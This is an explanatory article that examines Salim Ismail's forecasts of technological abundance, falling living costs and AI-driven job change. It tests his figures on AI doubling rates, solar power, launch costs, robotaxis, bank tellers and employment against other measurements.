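# Salim Ismail on abundance, AI, jobs and basic income

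## Who Salim Ismail is and why he expects abundance

Salim Ismail is an Indian-born Canadian entrepreneur, author and speaker who advises companies on technological change. He was the founding executive director of Singularity University, a Californian company that runs courses for executives and is not an accredited university, and he is the lead author of the 2014 business book *Exponential Organizations*. He and Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University, argue that AI, solar power, robotics and several other technologies are improving so fast that scarce goods will become cheap and available to nearly everyone, which they call abundance. Ismail's views on work and on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, start from this prediction.

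### Career and business interests

Ismail worked as a software architect and consultant before he turned to start-ups. In 2007 Yahoo hired him to head Brickhouse, its internal incubator for new products, and he left the following year. "I spent all my time fighting the company," he told Geoff Nielson in *The AI Comet Has Struck*, an Info-Tech podcast interview from early 2026. He said that the more disruptive an idea was, the less Yahoo could cope with it. Most of his later advice to companies is about how to get around this problem.

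He then helped to build Singularity University. *Salim Ismail* (Danaylov, 2011), an interview filmed on its campus, already discusses his term "exponential organization". Danaylov also reports, with some surprise, that Ismail was not a singularitarian, meaning someone who believes that machine intelligence will at some point surpass human intelligence.

The 2014 book grew out of the university's courses. Ismail says executives kept asking at the end of a week of lectures what they should do on Monday. He and his co-authors, Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest, spent a year and a half studying 150 of the fastest-growing start-ups and drew a common model from them. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Review* quotes their test for an exponential organization, which is at least a tenfold improvement in output over four to five years, or 58 to 78 per cent a year. Because the sample included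 only successful firms, it can show how they operate but not how many others did the same things and failed.

Ismail co-founded and chairs OpenExO, which says it has a community of more than 40,000 people, many of them consultants and coaches. In the Info-Tech interview, he described it as a distributed McKinsey. OpenExO sells a "Pro" membership for $2,997 a year, charges a further $499 to certify a consultant, and offers workshops to large companies. Ismail has also invested on the same theme, joining the venture-capital firm Rokk3r Fuel as a general partner in 2017. He is a regular panelist on Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, including the live episode listed in Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit*.

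So he earns money when executives believe that the change is close and unavoidable. In the same interview he told companies that they "don't really have a choice", and that OpenExO's coaches would guide many of them through it. Discussing jobs, he called himself "a bit of a radical optimist" and admitted that he could be wrong because of his rose-coloured glasses. His financial interest and his optimism don't prove him wrong, but they are good reasons to check his numbers against other people's measurements.

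### Where the thesis came from

Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler set out the idea of abundance in *Abundance* (2012), before Ismail's books appeared. In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) say the earlier book examined ten fast-improving technologies, including AI, robotics, sensors and biotechnology, that would soon let humanity meet everyone's basic needs. Their *Bold* (2015) turned the same outlook into advice for entrepreneurs and contains the scheme that Diamandis calls the six Ds.

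The six Ds are stages he expects a product to pass through, and photography is the clearest example. Once pictures are *digitized*, or stored as numbers, cameras start to improve at the pace of computer chips. Growth is then *deceptive* for some years, because doubling a very small number gives another very small number. A sensor that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 megapixels still takes useless photographs. Later doublings are large enough to be *disruptive*, and film companies such as Kodak collapse. The product is *demonetized* when its price falls towards zero because further copies cost almost nothing to supply. It is *dematerialized* when the separate camera is replaced by one in a phone, and *democratized* when billions of people own one.

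Ismail adopted this scheme. OpenExO's *The Oldest Dream*, a chapter of the second edition of *Exponential Organizations* (2023), restates the stages, and Diamandis was by then a co-author. OpenExO's *The Movement is Well Underway*, from the same edition, lists *Abundance* and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* among the books it builds on. Ismail's contribution was to apply these ideas to companies. Palo Alto Networks makes the same distinction: Diamandis explained abundance to the public in 2012, and two years later Ismail explained how a business could use the technologies behind it.

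Diamandis has since put dates on the forecasts. In February 2026 he and the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross released *Solve Everything*. According to Wissner-Gross's summary, The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, the last bottleneck on progress is scarce expert attention, and AI removes it as the cost of machine thinking falls towards the cost of electricity. The summary forecasts that AI will solve mathematics, code and physics in 2026 and 2027, then chemistry and biology by 2031, then energy, climate and food by 2035. The pair also write that bureaucratic drift, or an accident that freezes progress, could prevent this. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) describes the movement around such books as a recurring mood among technologists, founders and investors, which seems about right.

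Ismail did not co-write *Solve Everything*, so its timetable should not be attributed to him. He is close to it, though, and uses the phrase "Solve Everything" in the subtitle of *The Organizational Singularity*, his 2026 digital book about companies in which AI systems coordinate most of the work.

### A dozen doublings

In the Info-Tech interview, Ismail began his argument by saying that earlier periods had perhaps one technology accelerating at a time, while a dozen are now doubling together. With these exponential technologies, what a given sum of money buys doubles at a roughly regular interval. He put the interval at nine months for drones, a year for the resolution of brain imaging and 22 months for solar energy. However, the brain imaging figure is for resolution, not price, and he did not say what was doubling for solar.

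The standard example is Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Diamandis and Kotler say this growth spreads to other fields because a technology that can be expressed in computer code improves whenever computers do. Even for Moore's law, they give inconsistent doubling periods, eighteen months on one page and a year on the next.

Ismail argues that people underrate such growth because they extrapolate in straight lines. In his stock example, thirty ordinary steps of a metre each take him to the other end of his house. If the distance doubles with every step instead, he has gone 2^30 metres by the thirtieth, or 1,073,741,824, which is about 26 times round the Earth. He has covered only one kilometre by step ten and about 1,050 kilometres by step twenty, a thousandth of the final distance, and he covers half of the final distance in the last step.

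The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether any particular technology will double thirty times or how long that would take. Thirty doublings would take 22 and a half years at Ismail's rate for drones and 55 years at his rate for solar energy. He also likes to ask how thick a sheet of paper would be after fifty folds (roughly 113 million kilometres, three-quarters of the way to the Sun), and concedes that the fiftieth fold would be hard. He gives that concession too little weight, because physical processes run into limits and a doubling curve doesn't show where those limits are.

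### How fast is AI doubling?

Ismail said that AI doubles every eight to ten weeks, but he did not say what is doubling or cite a study. This doubling time is shorter than the 6 to 30 months he gave moments later for the whole set of technologies.

Published measurements show slower progress. The research nonprofit METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete on its own. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months over six years, and about every four months since 2023. Naam, another technology optimist, also uses seven months in *Two Hours of AI Optimism*. Task length doesn't measure price, so capability per dollar is closer to Ismail's definition. According to a summary from Learning Library, the investment firm Air Street Capital's State of AI report finds that capability per dollar doubles every three to eight months.

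| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified (Ismail, Info-Tech) | 8–10 weeks | 37- to 90-fold | 4.6–5.8 years |
| Task length since 2023 (Shimabukuro) | about 4 months | 8-fold | 10 years |
| Task length over six years (Shimabukuro) | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | 17.5 years |
| Capability per dollar (Learning Library) | 3–8 months | 2.8- to 16-fold | 7.5–20 years |

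Small differences in doubling times lead to very large differences over a year. Ismail's eight-week figure may come from the growth of computing power. Diamandis and Kotler write that computing power grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022 and is now heading towards a hundredfold a year, which would mean doubling in just under eight weeks. If so, Ismail is treating growth in an input to AI, at a rate not yet reached, as the improvement in what AI can do. Commercial growth doesn't support the figure either. Ismail cites a rise in the AI company Anthropic's annualized revenue from about $1 billion in December 2024 to $44 billion in May 2026, which is one doubling every three months or so.

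In that book he says his forecasts will be wrong in specific numbers but right in direction. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but the eight-to-ten-week figure describes the present. A better-supported estimate is that AI's abilities double every four to seven months, which is still much faster than Moore's law and enough for the rest of his argument.

### From doubling to free copies

Ismail then argues that the technologies multiply one another's effects when combined. His examples are electric flying cars, which combine drones and computing, and blockchains, which combine cryptography and computing. Diamandis and Kotler call this convergence and give a better example, a retinal implant that draws on advances in computing, AI, chip-making and materials. In a trial with 32 nearly blind patients, average eyesight improved from 20/450 to 20/160.

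Convergence produces things that no single technology could. It has a weaker effect on cost, because combining technologies may multiply their capabilities but still means adding up the cost of each part. If a treatment requires a $500 device and $500 of skilled labour, and the device halves in price every year while the price of labour stays the same, the total will never fall below $500. The retinal implant, for example, would still require about eighty minutes of surgery even if the chip became much cheaper.

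Ismail also holds that anyone can now cheaply use advanced tools that were once available only to governments and corporate laboratories. In the Info-Tech interview he said that $20 a month and a million dollars buy "basically the same thing" in AI. This is close to true for one person asking questions, but his own examples show that it isn't true for a company. He reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and that the software firm Salesforce pays Anthropic roughly $300 million a year. Every answer from an AI model takes some chip time and electricity, so heavy use costs more.

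Ismail's whole case for abundance depends on marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. *Exponential Organizations* explains it through photographs. Each film picture cost about a dollar, including the roll and processing. With a digital camera, an extra picture costs essentially nothing, whether someone takes five or five hundred. OpenExO's *Healing the World* extends the point to other products, saying that people have cut the cost of making and sending each additional copy to zero by digitizing them.

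Ismail's own contribution is to look for the same fall in cost on the supply side of a business. In early 2026 he said that Airbnb can list another bedroom for almost nothing, whereas Hyatt has to build a hotel. The comparison explains Airbnb's growth well, but only Airbnb's marginal cost nearly disappears. The host still has to pay the mortgage and wash the sheets, and the guest still has to pay for the room.

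Firms that made their money by selling scarce things then have a problem. Ismail told Info-Tech that for 10,000 years there was no business without scarcity, an idea that a passage in Quotewise's *Salim Ismail* credits to the technology analyst Jerry Michalski. Ismail's answer is for firms to sell subscriptions, so that customers pay for access to a plentiful product instead of buying units of a scarce one. He gives two cases in which he thinks this change is already complete.

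His first example is the telephone. He said that a call cost a dollar a minute twenty-five or thirty years ago, and that he can now talk to his son by video from anywhere for free. A dollar a minute fits international calls of that period, but many American households already had local calls at a flat monthly rate. An additional minute is now free, though the handset, data plan and network still cost money, and most families pay for them every month. The price of a call no longer depends on distance, which is a real gain, especially for people with relatives abroad.

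The second example is recorded music. Seven or eight companies used to sell albums at about $20 each, and now Spotify rents out nearly everything for a monthly fee. Here too, an extra copy is free to supply, but the listener still pays because copyright lets the owners charge for access. Universal, Sony and Warner own much of the music that Spotify streams and collect royalties on it, although Ismail speaks of the old record companies as finished. Concert seats are as scarce as ever, and Ismail expects people to spend more on live performance as machines take over other work.

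Both cases therefore support the demonetization of copies, though the cost moves elsewhere and often shrinks. Ismail builds a much larger claim on them. The foreword to *Exponential Transformation* (Ismail, Palao and Lapierre, 2019) defines abundance as near-zero-cost access to energy, food, health care and education for every person on Earth, and in 2026 Ismail expected health care, education, transport and utilities to be demonetized as music was. But a network can carry all of a song or a voice because they are entirely information, while only part of a hospital stay or a bus journey is.

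## Whether cheaper technology makes living cheap

Ismail also applies his argument to physical goods and services. In Info-Tech's interview from early 2026, his examples were solar power and the clean water it could provide, rocket launches, and cars. He pointed out that rockets involve "real physics" and not social media. Costs have fallen steeply in parts of all these industries, but it is less clear that customers' bills have fallen too, and his most dramatic numbers are forecasts.

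### Solar power and free water

Ismail says that solar energy is almost free once the equipment to capture it is in place. Free energy would make desalination free, and clean water would eliminate about half of the world's infectious disease. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Deflationary Singularity*, which summarizes a talk he gave on the podcast *Milk Road AI* in late 2025 or early 2026, puts free energy five to ten years away.

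Solar generation has become much cheaper. Arbib and Seba (2020), in *Rethinking Humanity*, put its cost at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and less than 4 cents ten years later. They run RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, and expect solar power with batteries to approach 1 cent. In *Clean electrification is inevitable*, Roberts (2025) interviews the energy strategist Kingsmill Bond, who argues that electric technology is winning because it is cheaper and more efficient, whatever politicians think about the climate.

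Electricity hasn't become cheaper for American households. The average price they paid rose by around 30 per cent, from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to about 17 cents in 2025, outpacing general inflation. In 2026, Columbia Energy Exchange was still discussing the causes of price increases. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and households also pay for wires, storage and standby power stations. If generation made up half of a 17-cent price and became free, households would still pay 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

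Free electricity would cut the price of desalinated water from the cheapest large plants by about a third. A modern plant uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours to make a cubic metre of fresh water from seawater, which comes to 14 cents at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cheapest large plants sell water for roughly 40 to 50 cents a cubic metre. The rest of the price covers the plant, its membranes and its staff, and pumping the water inland costs extra.

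Ismail's figure for disease is too high, at least if he means deaths. The World Health Organization attributes about 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to unsafe water, poor sanitation and poor hygiene combined. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria together kill about two and a half million people a year, and pneumonia kills more than two million. None of these diseases comes from drinking dirty water. Clean water would still save many lives, but many of the places that lack it need pipes, sewers and treatment works, which cheap desalination doesn't supply.

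### Rocket launches

Ismail put the cost of a Space Shuttle launch about twenty years ago at $600 million, a launch on SpaceX's reusable rocket at $60 million, and a future Relativity Space launch at $6 million. The first two figures are about right. Estimates for the Shuttle run from $450 million to $1.5 billion a flight, depending on whether they include the programme's fixed costs, and SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at about $70 million. But the Shuttle could carry about 27 tonnes to low orbit, and a Falcon 9 that recovers its booster can carry roughly 17, so the cost per tonne fell closer to fivefold than tenfold.

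The $6 million is a forecast. When Ismail gave it, Relativity had launched only one small rocket, which failed to reach orbit in 2023. StationLM's summary of a January 2026 episode of *Moonshots* with Elon Musk includes a bolder forecast of $10 to $100 per kilogram for a fully reusable Starship. Customers pay about $4,000 per kilogram for a Falcon 9 launch.

SpaceX's prices also show that a company can cut its costs without passing on the savings. Musk said in 2020 that launching a reused Falcon 9 cost SpaceX about $15 million, yet the list price has risen since, because no rival could undercut it. Arbib and Seba warn that "cost is not price" and fear that a few owners of the new technology could keep most of the benefit.

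### Shared cars

Ismail's claim that a car stands idle 94 per cent of the time is roughly correct. The other 6 per cent is 86 minutes a day, a little more than a typical American driver spends at the wheel. He concluded that shared, self-driving cars would make transport ten to twenty times more efficient.

A car that carried passengers day and night would be used about 17 times as much as one in use 6 per cent of the time. No fleet can get near this, because most people travel at the same hours, and the cars have to charge and drive empty between passengers. More driving also wears a car out sooner, so sharing saves much less than the idle time suggests unless the car lasts more miles. Arbib and Seba have a good answer. They say electric vehicles can last half a million miles, against about 140,000 for a petrol car. The purchase price of a $40,000 car would then come to 8 cents a mile instead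 of 29, before energy, cleaning and repairs.

Lifeboat Foundation reports a future driverless fare of 20 cents a mile, but fares so far are much higher. In San Francisco in 2025, the price-comparison service Obi found that a driverless Waymo ride averaged about $20, while Uber and Lyft charged about $15 for a ride with a human driver. Passengers were willing to pay extra for the driverless car, so Waymo had little reason to charge less. RethinkX predicted in 2017 that shared electric robotaxis would disrupt transport as soon as 2021 and provide 95 per cent of US passenger miles by 2030, which now looks far too early.

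### Living on $250 a month

Ismail's boldest forecast is a fall in the cost of living to $250 a month per person, covering housing, food, health care and education. The figure comes from a Lifeboat Foundation summary, not a transcript, so the wording may not be his. The summary calls the change a tenfold reduction but gives no calculation.

Arbib and Seba published the same figure in a 2020 book, and Ismail may have taken it from them, although the summary names no source. They wrote that the "American Dream" could cost less than $250 a month by 2030 and half that by 2035. This would buy a person 1,000 miles of travel, 2,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, complete nutrition, 100 litres of water a day, continuing education, communications and 500 square feet of living space. The book's only support for the figure is a note that reads "RethinkX calculation". RethinkX's *New Report*, the press release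 for the book, gives the same price but leaves out the living space. Ismail's list includes health care, but the two RethinkX lists do not.

The $250 total is hard to reproduce even with optimistic prices. The travel costs $200 at Ismail's 20 cents a mile, and the energy costs $20 at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which leaves $30 for everything else. New American houses have recently cost around $160 per square foot to build, so 500 square feet would cost $80,000, or $222 a month over thirty years, before interest and land. At 2025 household prices, the energy alone would cost $340 if it were all electricity.

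US households spent an average of $81,905 in 2025, up 4.3 per cent in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). With about 2.5 people per household, that is roughly $2,700 per person per month, so $250 would indeed be a cut of at least tenfold. The table uses the bureau's breakdown for 2024.

| Category | Household, per month | Per person, per month | In Ismail's $250? |
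|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $2,189 | $876 | Yes |
| Transport | $1,110 | $444 | No |
| Food | $847 | $339 | Yes |
| Personal insurance and pensions | $816 | $327 | No |
| Health care | $516 | $207 | Yes |
| Entertainment | $301 | $120 | No |
| Education | $131 | $52 | Yes |
| Everything else | $634 | $254 | No |
| Total | $6,545 | $2,618 | |

The average American spends more than $250 a month on food, so the sum would fall short even if housing, health care and education were free. The table also understates the cost of health care, because employers and governments pay most of the bill. The United States spends about $15,000 a year per person on health care, or $1,250 a month.

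Close to half of humanity lives on about $250 a month or less, even after adjusting for lower local prices. That is far below the American average, but these people lack the American-standard housing and hospitals that Ismail also promises.

### Why some things stay expensive

Since 1950, food has fallen from 29.7 to 12.4 per cent of American spending, and clothing from 11.5 to 2.6 per cent, according to the Niskanen Center. Housing's share has not fallen, partly because productivity in construction appears to have declined for decades. The Centre for Independent Studies' *Hours, Not Dollars* finds a similar split in both countries it covers. Relative to wages, electronics, communications and clothing have become much cheaper, while housing, education and health care have become more expensive.

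In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol offered an explanation for why some services don't get cheaper. Suppose a factory worker and a nurse each earn $20 an hour. New machines double what the factory worker produces, and competition for workers raises the factory wage to $40, so the labour cost of each product stays the same. The hospital then has to pay $40 too or lose its nurses, but a nurse can't wash twice as many patients in an hour. An hour of care costs twice as much, only because other work became more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Care never becomes cheap, but people don't become poorer, since the factory worker can still buy an hour of care with an hour's wages.

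This explains less than people often claim. If a service always takes the same number of hours, its price should rise as fast as wages, but the prices of housing, education and health care have risen faster. The Centre for Independent Studies attributes the difference to limited supply, heavy subsidies and regulation. Ismail would agree with some of this, since he complains, according to Lifeboat Foundation, that protected professions hold back cheaper methods such as telemedicine. Where such protections keep prices high, the remedy is to change the law, and better technology may not be enough.

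If robots halved the cost of building a house, buyers could use the savings to outbid one another for the same well-placed plots of land. Status goods also stay expensive, because part of their appeal is that few people can have them. Ismail gave an example when he told Info-Tech that buyers prefer a flawed natural diamond to a perfect one from a laboratory.

Some economists extend the argument to the whole economy. Chad Jones of Stanford, interviewed by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), recounted the story heads of AI companies tell, in which AI first automates software engineering. In his work on "weak links", he explains why the gains may then spread slowly. Most products need many inputs that can't replace one another, so the input that improves slowest limits total output.

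If a product always needs the same mix of inputs, its new cost as a fraction of the old one is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, where *s* is the share of the cost that technology can reduce and *k* is the factor by which it does so. If technology makes inputs that account for 90 per cent of the cost ten times cheaper, the total falls to 0.1 + 0.09, or 19 per cent of what it was, so the product becomes about five times cheaper rather than ten. If everything in a household budget except housing became free, a third of present spending would remain, and living would be three times cheaper.

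Economists describe the general case with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the input that improves slowly takes a growing share of spending as the others get cheaper. AI is an input that is quickly getting cheaper. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. That is strong evidence for demonetization, but few households spend much on tokens.

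### Robots and the price of human time

Optimists can reply that Baumol assumed nursing and teaching need human hours. In the Khosla Ventures essay *AI*, the investor Vinod Khosla imagines a future in which machines have taken most jobs in health care, law, engineering, shops and restaurants, and everything is "substantially cheaper". At the World Economic Forum's 2026 annual meeting in Davos, Musk predicted that robots would outnumber people. Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), with the economist Anton Korinek, considers what would change if labour stopped being the main bottleneck in production.

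A robot that could do a nurse's whole job would save a great deal of money. If it cost $30,000 and worked 5,000 hours a year for four years, it would cost $1.50 an hour, plus power and repairs. Care would get cheaper as robots did, and Baumol's argument would no longer apply to it. This is the strongest argument for Ismail's view and a serious one, although cheaper robots would not make land cheaper.

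The idea that technology will make living cheap doesn't fit well with what Ismail says about medicine and education. He expects AI to make the diagnosis so that the doctor can spend more time with the patient, and he expects teachers to become mentors once software delivers the lessons. Both changes might greatly improve the service, but if the doctor's time goes to longer appointments, the patient or the insurer still has to pay for it. Lifeboat Foundation reports that he nonetheless forecasts that the cost of education will fall to zero within three to five years.

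Cheaper services might not lower overall prices, because central banks generally aim for mild inflation. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk expects output to grow faster than the money supply, while other commentators expect AI only to slow the rise in prices. Even if prices do fall, living becomes no more affordable if incomes fall by the same proportion. Khosla warns, according to Fortune (2026), that falling prices and squeezed wages could deepen inequality.

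The best test is how many hours a person on an ordinary wage must work to pay for a month's rent, a day in a nursing home or an hour of childcare. If those hours fell for several years without new subsidies or worse quality, Ismail would have good evidence that demonetization had spread beyond information. Robotaxi fares may provide evidence sooner, because the cars already work and the driver is the largest cost of an ordinary taxi ride. A fare well below Uber's, in a city where several driverless fleets compete, would be an early sign that AI can make a human service cheap.

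## Whether AI will leave enough jobs

Most people pay their bills from wages, so cheaper goods help them only if they still have work. Ismail expects they will. He thinks AI will let a typical company run on 20 to 30 per cent of its present staff, and that people will then start so many new companies that employment recovers after a temporary drop. He makes this prediction confidently in interviews, but the draft of his 2026 book contains figures that count against it.

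### Ismail's case

His main evidence is history. In early 2026 he told Info-Tech that every wave of technology had caused a temporary fall in work and then created more jobs than anyone could have imagined. He replied "I don't buy it" to people who say this time is different.

Ismail expects people to move up to harder tasks. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, would do much of the knowledge work, while people oversaw them and handled exceptions. In customer service, AI would answer easy questions and reset passwords, leaving difficult problems to experts. In his draft, Ismail says this has already happened in accounting. Clerks used to enter every transaction by hand. Software now does that, and accountants judge the ambiguous cases and sign the statements.

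Ismail also thinks customers will keep paying to watch people perform. Computers can beat every grandmaster, but he says chess is more popular than ever because people want to see whether a human can find the right move under pressure. This is a good reason to expect some jobs to survive however capable AI becomes, but a weaker reason to expect many to survive, since audiences tend to concentrate on a few stars. The United States, for example, has fewer than 25,000 professional athletes but nearly three million customer service representatives.

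Ismail told Info-Tech that the "only real job description of the future" would be entrepreneur. He imagines teams of five to ten building billion-dollar companies, and sixteen-year-olds starting companies with a few friends to solve a problem they care about. AI makes starting a company much cheaper, but it doesn't make customers easier to find. About half of new American businesses close within five years, and their founders need something to live on in the meantime.

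### The Organizational Singularity

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could in principle buy every hour of work from one another in a market. He answered that using a market is costly. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check the result, while a manager can assign the task to an employee. Management has costs too, and they rise as a company grows. A company therefore expands until arranging one more task internally costs as much as buying it outside.

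Ismail believes AI has made this reasoning obsolete. He says a large company may need months of approvals to get a web page built, while an outsider will do it for $50. OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Summary* (2026) defines the Organizational Singularity as the moment when coordination becomes effectively free. AI agents would then pass information around the company, make routine decisions and improve their own workflows, with people checking the results. The company would survive mainly because someone has to be legally and morally responsible for what it does. Ismail calls the gap between what AI can do and what it can be held accountable for the "Fiduciary Wedge".

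Under Coase's theory, cheaper coordination can make companies larger or smaller. In the same 1937 article, he noted that the telephone could make them larger because it helped managers control distant operations. The effect depends on whether an invention cuts the cost of managing more than the cost of using a market, and AI may cut both.

The theory also concerns where work happens, so it can't predict how much work there will be for people. If a company replaces an employed designer with a freelancer, a person still has the work, which isn't true if it replaces her with an AI agent. Ismail's forecast involves a great deal of replacing people with AI agents, so he needs a separate argument that new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

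### Five times as many companies

That argument implies that total employment would be 100 to 150 per cent of today's if companies keep 20 to 30 per cent of their staff and there are five times as many companies. Ismail told Info-Tech that he was still "mapping that out", and he gave no evidence for the fivefold increase in companies.

The calculation works only if the new companies are as big as the shrunken old ones. Suppose a company of 1,000 people shrinks to 250. Four new companies of 250 would more than replace the 750 lost jobs, but four of Ismail's ten-person start-ups would replace only 40. It would take 75 such start-ups to replace them all.

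The target would be harder to reach in the future his draft describes, which imagines organizations in 2036 that keep far fewer people than he suggested in the interview.

| Imagined organization | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2036 | Share kept | Times as many needed to keep jobs level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy manufacturer | 28,000 | 3,200 | 11% | 8.8 |
| Retail bank | 92,000 | 11,000 | 12% | 8.4 |
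| Licensing agency | 14,000 | 3,800 | 27% | 3.7 |
| Typical mature firm | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10 |

If there were five times as many companies like the manufacturer, 43 per cent of the original jobs would still be missing. The licensing agency is a national authority, so nobody will found several more like it. Ismail still included the fall from 500 people to 50 in slides he presented on 24 August 2026. But he expects companies to hire outside specialists for short projects, so some of the people no longer on the payroll would still have work, though not a permanent job.

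Demand is a bigger difficulty. The imagined manufacturer produces four times as much with 3,200 people as it did with 28,000, which is 35 times as much per worker. To employ as many people as before at that productivity, manufacturers would have to sell 35 times as much, which means growing by about 34 per cent a year for twelve years. The same calculation for the 50-person firm, which handles ten times the volume of its predecessor, gives a hundredfold increase, or 47 per cent a year. Demand for computing has grown that fast, but such growth is hard to imagine for machinery or mortgages. New companies could sell other things, but people would still have to want an enormous amount of them.

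Ismail also writes that the imagined bank's data gives it an advantage that new entrants cannot copy, and that the bank gains market share from its rivals. This fits badly with a jobs forecast that depends on very large numbers of new entrants succeeding.

### Phantom jobs

In the same draft, Ismail warns of "phantom jobs", jobs that economic growth would normally have created but that never appeared because AI did the work. The idea relies on Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links growth in output to falls in unemployment. He credits David Shrier of Imperial College with an estimate of about 19 million phantom jobs in the United States and 9 million in Europe. He also writes of a shortfall of 155 million jobs across the US and European OECD economies over a decade.

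Ismail gives no title or method for Shrier's modelling and does not make clear whether the 155 million figure is also Shrier's. That number would be more than a third of those countries' current jobs. A shortfall that large is hard to reconcile with his assurance to Info-Tech, only months earlier, that history did not support such fears. He left all the phantom-job figures out of his August slides, though he may have just needed a shorter presentation.

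The figure of 19 million looks too high. Only seven to eight million Americans were unemployed in late 2025, so employers could not have filled 19 million extra jobs unless many millions of people had joined the labour force. Levanon gives a smaller estimate in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. Employment in American finance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, and by 2026 it was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that trend. Readers can at least check this calculation, although higher interest rates and excessive hiring after the pandemic could explain part of the gap.

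### Bank tellers, robots and clerks

Ismail's favourite historical example is the cash machine. He told Info-Tech that it made branches ten times cheaper to run, that banks opened ten times as many, and that the number of tellers "didn't change at all". The economist James Bessen popularised the example, but with much smaller numbers. He found that the average urban branch in the United States employed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Together, these changes left 93 per cent of the original jobs, so new branches made up for most of the loss. The total number of American bank branches roughly doubled between 1980 and the peak around 2009, far short of a tenfold increase, and looser laws on where banks could open branches caused some of the growth.

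Ismail omits the later fall in the number of tellers in the United States, from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023. Customers had begun to bank on their phones, which replaced the visit to the branch, whereas the cash machine had replaced only part of what happened there. Ismail's own imagined bank likewise cuts its branches from 4,200 to 180.

He also cites South Korea, Sweden and Germany, which he says have both the most robots and the lowest unemployment in the world. The table shows the International Federation of Robotics' robot figures for 2023 alongside unemployment in 2024.

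| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 2.8% |
| Singapore | 770 | 2.0% |
| China | 470 | 5.1% (urban) |
| Germany | 429 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 419 | 2.5% |
| Sweden | 347 | 8.4% |
| United States | 295 | 4.0% |

Ismail is right about South Korea and roughly right about Germany, but Sweden has one of the highest unemployment rates in the European Union. The figures show that a country can have many robots and low unemployment, but not that the robots created the jobs, because ageing countries that are short of workers have more reason to buy robots.

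His accounting example is better, but it also has a problem. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose routine work computers also took over. Software removed the simpler parts of the accounting clerks' work, so the remaining work needed more expertise. Their pay rose, but there were fewer of them. Software removed the parts of inventory clerks' work that needed expertise, so more people could do the job and pay fell. Workers can therefore earn more while their occupation shrinks, or keep their jobs but earn less.

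### Can AI do the new work too?

Cash machines could count banknotes but couldn't sell mortgages, so bank tellers could move into sales. An AI agent may be able to do both. Whether history is a good guide depends mostly on whether AI can also do the new jobs that people would move into. Ismail's examples of past technologies don't address this, because none of those technologies could learn the new jobs.

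Korinek argues that once machines can do whatever workers do, a shortage of workers may no longer limit production, because companies can add machines much faster than people can raise and train children. Some jobs would probably remain, but competition from AI would limit their pay. If an AI agent can do an hour's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that. The question for Ismail is then whether enough jobs will pay people enough to live on, which is harder to answer than whether any jobs will remain.

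Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects AI to cause heavy job losses soon. He debated Ismail on Diamandis's podcast in June 2025, after the panel had discussed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was displacing workers faster than they could adapt. According to *Moonshots EP 176*, a summary of the episode, Gawdat predicted unemployment of 20 to 40 per cent in some sectors within two to three years. Ismail replied by citing the bank tellers and an Uber driver who had moved into renting out cars and managing Airbnb properties. Gawdat said the panel's optimism reflected "problems of privilege". He had a point, because one resourceful driver shows that such a change is possible but not that millions of people could make it at once. But employment figures up to 2026 show nothing close to the unemployment Gawdat predicted, though his forecast runs to between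 mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Ismail's strongest reply is that people will still need to supervise the machines. But some of his own material suggests this work will shrink. In his draft, he says a well-built AI system should need people to overrule it less and less often. If one decision in ten needs a human at first and one in a hundred does later, a company needs a tenth as many supervisors for the same volume of work. He also told Info-Tech that doctors diagnose correctly 74 per cent of the time alone and 76 per cent with AI, while AI alone is correct 88 per cent of the time. He would therefore leave diagnosis to AI. If those figures hold in ordinary practice, putting a doctor in charge of the AI's diagnosis makes it less accurate, and hospitals would have little medical reason to pay for the oversight.

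By August 2026 Ismail had become more doubtful about how many people could move up. His slides divide a company's workforce into a top 20 per cent who thrive, a bottom 20 per cent who lose their jobs first, and a middle 60 per cent of competent coordinators whose work AI compresses. He wrote that telling this middle group they are now exception handlers is "a category error dressed as opportunity", although he had offered workers that role in the interview earlier that year.

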